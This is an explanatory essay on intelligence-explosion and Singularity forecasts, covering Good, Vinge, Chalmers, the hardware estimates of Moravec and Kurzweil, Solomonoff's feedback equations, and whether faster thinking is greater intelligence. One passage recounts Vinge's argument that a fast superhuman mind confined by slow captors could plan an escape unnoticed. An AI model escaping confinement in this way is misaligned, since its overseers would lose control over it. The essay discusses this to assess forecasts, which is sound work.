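# The Sudden Intelligence Explosion as a Forecast and as a Plot, and Why the Singularity of the 1990s and 2000s Dated

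## What does the claim of a sudden intelligence explosion say?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI in a loop, speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. In 1993 the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a broader prediction, the Singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier forecasts fail.

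The loop is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build even better ones, and progress may or may not explode as a result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of the loop, Ord (2026) uses the term even when people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fade.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument more than once before it caught on. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM lecture, already described a machine that designs a better machine, leading to an "explosion". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) explained how the process might start. The main problem would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce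 a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that the date would be 1978. A footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought there was probably none.

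The version that later writers quote came from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. As premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people do, and could design one better than itself.
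4. Its successor could do the same, and so could each successor after that.
5. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good thought it "more probable than not" that they would do so within the twentieth century.)

I. J. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to explain how to control it.

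The argument depends on the idea that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, which a better machine does better. This is hard to fault for the first round. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. The next round needs a further assumption, that the more intelligent successor is also a better designer, by enough to keep the process going.

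In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) named this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also described how it could fail, with a 10 percent gain in intelligence yielding only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the machines level off about 21 percent above where they started, whereas if the gain holds at 10 percent per generation, they pass a hundred times the starting level in the forty-ninth generation. Both series begin with the same step, so one successful round of self-improvement is weak evidence about which is under way.

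Chalmers pointed out that the argument needs only one capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, provided that the other abilities people care about rise along with it. This is a weaker requirement than Good's, which was a machine that beats people at everything.

The premises are compatible with a generation of machines that takes a day and with one that takes forty years. Chalmers got the speed from an extra premise, that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than our brains. Vinge also relied on hardware.

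### Vinge's Singularity

The word "singularity" entered the subject separately from Good's argument. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of one of the founders of computing, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change. He wrote that it gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form, but he did not mention machines. Von Neumann did have an idea close to Good's in the theory of automata (idealised self-operating machines), in a passage quoted by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Automata below a critical size can only build simpler automata, but above that size the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing more capable ones.

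Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, cited the von Neumann remark with a reservation: it seemed to be about ordinary progress, whereas Vinge took superhuman intellect to be the essence of the matter. He saw four ways to get it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
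- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident that one of them would work. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. So the Singularity he described in 1993 does not depend on AI that designs AI, though it depends heavily on computer hardware, which every route except the biological one requires.

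Hardware matters because an AI system's ability depends partly on how much calculation goes into it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for calculating something. The central algorithms in current AI train a system (a "model") by running it on enormous numbers of examples or practice tasks and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it does better. Using the trained model to answer a question or write a program takes far less calculation each time. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI systems, and algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a given amount of compute yields. Ability can therefore rise because compute grows or because somebody finds a better design. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to have "vast artificial neural circuitry".

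Vinge's forecast relied on the growth of computing power. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is exponential growth, meaning growth by the same percentage in every period. At that rate a quantity grows 32-fold in ten years, about 1,000-fold in twenty and about 33,000-fold in thirty. But the curve is smooth, and no point on it is special. Predicting a Singularity from it requires the further assumption that crossing some level of computing power, such as that of a human brain, lets machines do something new.

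Based on the trend, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still assumed that computation would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades. He had also considered how the forecast might fail. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines that never "wake up".

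Vinge bases his claim of suddenness on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running what-ifs in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would surpass us as we surpassed the animals, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had felt the effects first. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", which was getting closer. Galactic empires had once seemed to lie beyond it, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did.

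### Three ideas with one name

By the 2000s "singularity" had come to mean many things. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings, including the moment when progress begins to slow down and the literal mathematical singularity, in which some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Few people, if any, believe in the mathematical version. The most useful division is an earlier, shorter one by Yudkowsky (2007). His essay, written for an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

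| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future weirder than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so the future beyond them is unpredictable | Vinge |
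| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the climb reaches superintelligence before physics stops it | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that no such description is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress would stop following the old curve as soon as faster minds took over the work.

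A person can believe any one of the three ideas without the other two. For example, change can accelerate without a superhuman mind, because engineers use good tools to build better ones, which speeds up later work. Vinge accepted that this could happen and thought it would produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

The horizon past which we cannot forecast does not depend on a loop of self-improvement. If biologists raised one generation of people far above us in intellect, and that generation had no wish to raise another, our forecasts would still fail. When pressed on this point in an online discussion, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced the thesis to two claims, neither of which involves self-improvement: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress would then become qualitatively harder to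 understand.

Finally, AI can improve itself in a loop without speeding up technology in general or making the future impossible to predict. AI might improve very quickly while medicine still has to wait for clinical trials and construction for concrete to set. A mind can also be far more capable than ours without being completely unpredictable. A spectator who could not have predicted any of the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could still have predicted that it would beat the local club champion.

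Writers disagree about which idea the word "singularity" should name. Yudkowsky used it for the horizon because Vinge coined the term. Chalmers treated Good's loop as the core sense. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, reports that people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) have largely stopped using the word. One reason to use it for the horizon is that the other two ideas already have good names.

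### Soon, fast and discontinuous

Arguments about a "sudden" explosion treat three separate questions as one. "Soon" refers to when AI reaches roughly the human level. "Fast" refers to how long the takeoff lasts, where takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. "Discontinuous" refers to whether progress jumps well above the earlier trend.

Good's predicted date of 1978 was wrong, but that didn't refute the argument about the loop. Chalmers explicitly separated the argument from its timing by using deliberately loose timescales. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, then decades for AI beyond any human, and decades more for AI far beyond that. Someone who accepts all of this believes in eventual superintelligence but need not expect it soon, or expect the change to be fast or discontinuous. It is equally coherent to expect human-level AI in 2090 and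 think it will far surpass humans within a week.

Fast progress and discontinuous progress are easy to confuse. Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 100 and has doubled every year for a decade. The trend predicts 200 for next year. If a new system scores 1,600, three extra years of progress have arrived at once, which is a discontinuity. Now suppose the doublings get a little quicker, taking twelve months, then eleven, then ten. Each result is close to what the previous few would suggest, yet within a few years progress is extremely fast. This is super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

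The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects something like the smooth version. AISafety.info describes his forecast as a "slow takeoff" that still ends in explosive growth, and Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expected very fast change eventually, but they had a long-running debate about whether it would come as a sudden jump inside one self-improving system or build up gradually across many. A sudden jump also doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky now thinks that human researchers may produce big enough leaps through ordinary improvement of AI before recursive self-improvement begins.

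Some apparent jumps may also come from how people perceive machine intelligence. Sandberg worked through a simple model, taken from a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence starts very low and rises linearly, as $a + bt$. People barely notice differences between machines far below the human level but easily notice small differences near it, so the intelligence they perceive grows more like $e^{a+bt}$. The machines seem to make no progress for years and then pass quickly through the narrow human range, although their real rate of improvement has not changed.

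## How were faster computers supposed to cause it?

Good's premises don't determine how fast the loop runs. From the 1980s on, several writers based their estimates of its speed on the computer industry, where the price of a calculation had been falling for decades. They argued that computers would match the processing power of a human brain at a price people would pay, and that machines would then take over the design of computers. Because these machines would run on the hardware they were improving, each improvement would speed up work on the next.

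### Matching the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, became interested in computing power out of frustration with his mainframe in the early 1970s, which was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the field needed more computing power, and he tried to work out how much.

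His yardstick was the retina, a patch of brain tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand its job unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did the sum like this:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion ($10^9$) instructions per second.
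3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion ($10^{14}$).

Moravec's 1988 version started from the same billion but scaled it up by the number of neurons (nerve cells), which gave 10 trillion. In *The Universal Robot*, he equated that with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

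Both figures are for programs that do the same job as the tissue with less computation than simulating its neurons would take. Spread over 100 billion neurons, $10^{14}$ instructions per second leaves 1,000 for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that engineers might eventually replace whole groups of a thousand neurons with something that needs less computation. But he argued that if they have to build a working brain before they can find this shortcut, it will come too late to help produce the first human-level AI.

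Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions per second to do that, a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, and took the close match as support. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, one third might have seemed plausible too.

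Kurzweil instead counted the connections between neurons. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He used this figure in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he halved it to $10^{16}$ for a program that imitates what each brain region does, and gave $10^{19}$ for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail.

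| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Expected price and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | $10^{13}$ | $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | $10^{14}$ | $1,000 before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Count of connections | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $1,000 by about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of each brain region | $10^{16}$ | $1,000 around 2023 |

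Exponential growth makes the spread from $10^{13}$ to $10^{19}$ matter much less to a forecast than its size suggests. If computing per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the predicted date just over three years too early. On Kurzweil's growth curve, the requirement of $10^{19}$ delays the $1,000 brain only from 2023 to about 2032. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, while a minority suspected that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion, which is still only about 33 doublings.

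The forecasts were much more sensitive to the growth rate, and both men thought it was rising. Moravec estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, and his projection assumed it would keep falling.

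Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, comes almost entirely from this first step. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, traces the date to the point in the mid-2040s when the computing capacity industry adds each year would be a billion times that of all human brains combined. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion. By the same calculation, the capacity added each year would equal that of all human brains in the early 2030s, which sounds disruptive enough to serve as the threshold. The calculation also doesn't depend on machines designing better machines.

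### Handing over the design work

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had worked out the second step by 1985. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while people do all the research. Once artificial computer scientists match the human ones in total capacity, the workforce has doubled and the price halves in two years. He wrote this as a pair of equations:

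$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here $c$ is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1, $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ is yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff chose $A$ so that a community of size 1 doubles $x$ every four years. Money buys researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more researchers. The solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which makes it a singularity in the mathematical sense. This takes about four and a half years if the yearly budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21 years with a hundredth.

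Solomonoff put the start of this process decades away. He guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, ten thousand artificial researchers would have cost $100 billion, and he expected this to fall to $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations gave a scientific community of infinite size about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, and expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

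A tidier version replaces the number of researchers with their speed, and Ord presents Solomonoff's model this way. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers at twice the speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

| Doubling | Researchers' speed at the start | Time it takes | Time left until infinity |
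|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours | 34 hours |
| 20th | about 524,000 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

Yudkowsky gave the argument its popular form in 1996, on a mailing list for Extropians, enthusiasts for radical technology. He wrote that computing power doubles every two subjective years, so it goes to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reach human equivalence. Hanson (1996) quoted the post to object that computing power is not the same thing as smartness. Yudkowsky had used a similar argument in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that this argument illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, and that the argument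 left out gains in intelligence, as opposed to speed.

The speed doesn't have to double with each generation. Moravec looked for the smallest speed-up per generation that would still fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, and found that it was tiny. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the $n$th generation of machines is $n^2$ times as fast as the first. The intervals are then 2 years, 6 months, about 12 weeks and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If the $n$th generation is only $n^{1.1}$ times as fast, the total is about 21 years. If it is exactly $n$ times as fast, the intervals (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on) have no finite total, although the first million generations still take only about 29 years.

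The same boundary appears in his equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially, but if speed rises with the square of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) covered the cases in between with the equation $dx/dt = x^p$, starting from $x = 1$. Any $p$ above 1 makes $x$ infinite in a finite time, which is 1 for $p = 2$, 10 for $p = 1.1$ and 100 for $p = 1.01$.

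Kurzweil wanted to avoid an infinity because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He preferred equations in which the exponential growth rate itself grows exponentially. In one of them, this happens because the resources for computing grow at a fixed rate. Sandberg questioned that assumption because knowledge presumably helps the economy grow, and any such feedback would bring back the infinity.

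### What the series takes for granted

Moravec's result makes the argument look stronger than it is. His versions weaken the speed-up, but they all still assume that only computer speed limits research. The four-year series depends on at least three such assumptions.

- **Research is all thinking.** Suppose one of the first two years goes on thinking and the other on experiments that run no faster for a faster mind. The intervals become 2 years, 18 months, 15 months and so on, and never fall below a year. Progress ends up doubling once a year, with no infinity.
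- **Each doubling takes the same amount of work.** If each one takes half as much work again as the last, the series adds up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the extra speed only cancels the extra work, every doubling takes two years, and the result is an ordinary Moore's law.
- **Factories keep pace with designers.** An advanced chip spends around three months in the factory, so the series would already be in trouble at the fourth doubling. By the twentieth, somebody has to manufacture and install a new generation of computers in two minutes.

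The Extropians argued about some of this at the time. Hal Finney, a programmer, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Solomonoff had expected coordination to favor a large machine, because all its parts could have detailed access to one another, while human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of speech. He therefore thought a machine with $n$ times the capacity would do much more than $n$ times the science.

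There was some evidence for the second step. Moravec reported that the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market had shrunk from two years in the early 1980s to under nine months in the late 1990s, while engineers automated more of the design work. A shortening loop would produce this pattern, but so would fierce competition in a booming industry, which Moravec also described.

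Moravec also disagreed with people who expected chips to stop improving. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers had warned that progress would soon end because components would become too small and too hot to work reliably. Instead, progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in print in 1996, Moravec expected the industry to overcome the new obstacles as well.

### What the hardware did

The industry found ways around some of them. Leitl (1996) had told the same mailing list that smooth doubling was already over. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines, which use many processors at once, became mainstream, and complained that computers were hardly getting faster at moving data to and from memory.

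The rapid rise in clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, ended in the mid-2000s. Intel's fastest Pentium of 1993 ran at 66 million steps per second, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 at 3.8 billion. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors peaked at about 6 billion. Smaller transistors had previously run at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them and switch them faster without getting much hotter. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage without leaking too much current, faster clocks made chips overheat. Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip.

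This hardly mattered for the first step. The brain is a parallel machine, with slow neurons that all work at once, and Solomonoff had already written in 1985 that large parallel computers would be the cheapest way to match it. It mattered more for the four-year series, which depends on the same researcher thinking twice as fast after each doubling. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a job that can run side by side. If a twentieth of the job has to run in sequence, no number of processors will make the whole job more than twenty times faster. This is less of a problem for Solomonoff's own equations, because they count researchers, and parallel hardware can supply plenty of those. But two researchers can finish a two-year project in one year only if they can divide it between them.

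Supercomputers soon passed Moravec's estimates but came no nearer to having minds. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and exceeded his 1988 estimate of $10^{13}$ operations per second. An essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, put IBM's $30 million Blue Gene above his 1998 estimate of $10^{14}$ before the end of that decade.

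The chips that now run most AI descend from graphics processors, which apply the same simple arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025 priced at roughly $30,000 to $40,000, does about $2 \times 10^{15}$ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is about 20 times Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain and a fifth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure. Affordable hardware that matched Moravec's figure also arrived roughly when he predicted, since a $2,000 graphics card from 2025 does about $10^{14}$ calculations per second. But in 2023, $1,000 bought roughly a hundredth of the $10^{16}$ calculations per second Kurzweil had expected, because the doubling time for computing per dollar had gone back to two years or more.

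Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. A B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of fast memory, so by his estimate it would take more than 500 of them to match the brain's memory.

### Why matching the number was not enough

The number of operations a computer can perform per second limits which programs it can run in a reasonable time, but doesn't provide the programs. Most people who made the hardware argument knew this. Solomonoff thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take one to fifty years. Vinge expected the software to need so many false starts that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and hoped to get the software by studying the brain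 with scanners whose resolution was doubling every year.

Moravec came closest to treating hardware as what sets the pace of AI progress. He pointed out that computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had worked the whole time on machines running about a million instructions per second. Funding had dried up, and cheaper computers went to more people instead of giving each of them more power. On this view, AI's poor record was weak evidence about its prospects, because nobody had really tried it on adequate machines. In an exchange published with the 1998 paper, Hanson asked whether the field should then give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Moravec also held that intelligence needs both raw speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, since most human know-how is unconscious.

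Moravec had already noticed that programs could acquire that knowledge themselves on faster computers. In the 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on detectors that programmers had built by hand for parts of letters. As computers passed 100 million instructions per second, programs appeared that learned the letter shapes from examples. The extra computing power was doing work that programmers had done by hand, as well as running the same software faster.

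Large-scale training took this much further. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network to recognise images in less than a week, using two consumer graphics cards, and it easily beat the competing hand-built systems. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A brain running at Moravec's $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about a century to do that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which would take the same brain more than 6,000 years. The computing was used to find the program by training on an enormous quantity of text. A machine that only matched the brain's speed would have had too little time and text to do this. Hanson's question also has an answer of sorts, since a handful of companies with giant computers now train the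 leading models.

Once trained, GPT-3 needs only about 350 billion operations to produce a word or part of a word, which a brain would do in a few thousandths of a second at Moravec's rate. Moravec predicted in 1998 that learning would need far more computing power than using what had been learned. Big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning, and each robot would get a copy of the result. Solomonoff had seen even earlier why copying mattered for the loop. Training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but the second could copy its memory. A company that can afford to train one capable AI researcher can therefore afford to run many copies of it.

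## Does thinking faster amount to being more intelligent?

In the calculations that reached infinity in four years, the machines became faster at every step but never more intelligent. Vinge noticed this difference in the same paper that forecast the Singularity. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours, and it would probably gain a lot of experience but no human insight.

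### Speed and quality

Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours but much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in kind. He found the strong sort hard to describe, but expected such minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak sort.

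Even the weak sort of superhuman intelligence would be formidable. Vinge used this point to argue against Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. In Vinge's example, a person is locked at home with limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan an escape for a year while 32 seconds passed for the captors.

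Chalmers made a similar distinction in his 2010 paper. He called the hardware loop a speed explosion and reserved "intelligence explosion" for the case where each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. He also combined them by making each machine in the four-year series 10 percent more intelligent than the last as well as twice as fast. Speed and intelligence then both increase without limit within the four years, but speed increases much faster. After ten generations, the machines are about 1,000 times as fast as the first and only 2.6 times as intelligent.

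In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as we are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought any of them could eventually build the other two, so the difference might not matter much in the long run, though it could matter a lot in the short run. For example, he doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*.

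The sped-up dog is a good argument against treating speed as intelligence, but it may be a poor guide to machines that start at the human level. Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to calculus and computers, because more people spent longer thinking and writing preserved the results. Dogs have also had thousands of years and have accumulated nothing comparable. So there seems to be a threshold above which extra thinking time builds on itself, and what a fast mind could achieve depends on whether it is above that threshold. But our ancestors spent much of those 50,000 years trying things out, and thinking faster would not have sped that up.

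### Waiting for the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this complication into an objection in 2008. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly supposed that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

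Kelly was replying to a scenario in which the new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly objected that nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Somebody has to run the experiments, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but somebody has to test them against the real process, and those tests can go no faster than the process itself.

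In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories measure them, and it now makes many of these predictions in minutes. That is much closer to the scenario than Kelly's essay would lead one to expect. But the system learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, one at a time, over about fifty years.

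George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, made the same objection in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). He had believed in a very fast takeoff until he tried to ship hardware. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after twenty minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. Goods from China spend three weeks on a boat. People are also "barely in the loop" during a chip's three months in the factory, so replacing them with faster thinkers would save almost no time.

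Some of the delays in Hotz's examples are easier to shorten than others. The three weeks at sea are a choice, as he half admits, because air freight takes days but costs more. Part of the three months in the factory is spent waiting, and chipmakers can move an urgent batch to the front of the queue. A faster thinker with money can shorten many delays like these, but not the hours a wafer spends in each machine.

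Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the problem. It is the same limit that extra processors run into when part of a job has to run in sequence. If a share $p$ of the job goes $s$ times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments, doubling the speed of thought cuts it to 55 days. Thinking a thousand times as fast cuts it to ten days and about two hours. Even infinitely fast thought would leave the ten days of waiting, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

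| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Moderna's Covid vaccine is an extreme case. The company and its government partners settled the vaccine's genetic sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An infinitely fast designer would have saved only two days. Eleven months was still remarkably fast, since vaccines had usually taken many years. Companies and governments shortened the process by overlapping the stages of testing and by paying for production before the results were in.

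So Amdahl's law is sound, but the share of time spent waiting can change. Suppose the fast researcher uses some of those extra centuries of thought to design better experiments, and needs three days of them instead of ten. The 100-day project then takes just over three days, which is 32 times faster. Kelly himself expected a smarter machine to speed up discovery. His argument counts against instant results, but it is compatible with a tenfold speed-up, which would turn a decade of research into a year. Kelly (2017) later restated his argument more modestly, claiming that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

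### What extra thought can buy

There is also a reply to the fast dog example. A faster mind can use its speed to think longer before each answer, try more possibilities, or run many copies of itself side by side. If this produces better answers, the added speed looks like better-quality thinking from the outside.

In chess, thinking faster plainly does amount to being more intelligent. In the early 1980s the programmer Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play one another, all with the same knowledge of chess but each looking a different number of moves ahead. Each extra half-move added around 200 rating points on average, enough to score about 75% against the shallower version. The gains shrank at greater depths, though, and each extra half-move took several times as much calculation as the one before.

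More thinking helps language models as well. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. With one try at each problem, it solved 74 percent of a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Taking the most common answer from 64 tries raised this to 83 percent, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 tries raised it to 93 percent. An older model, GPT-4o, had solved 12 percent. The jump from 12 to 74 involved new training as well as longer thinking, but the rise from 74 to 93 came from giving the same model more tries.

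There is a simple way to see when this should succeed. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of producing the right answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand attempts will produce at least one success 63 percent of the time, and five thousand will do so more than 99 percent of the time. The dog's $q$ is presumably zero, so no number of attempts would help it.

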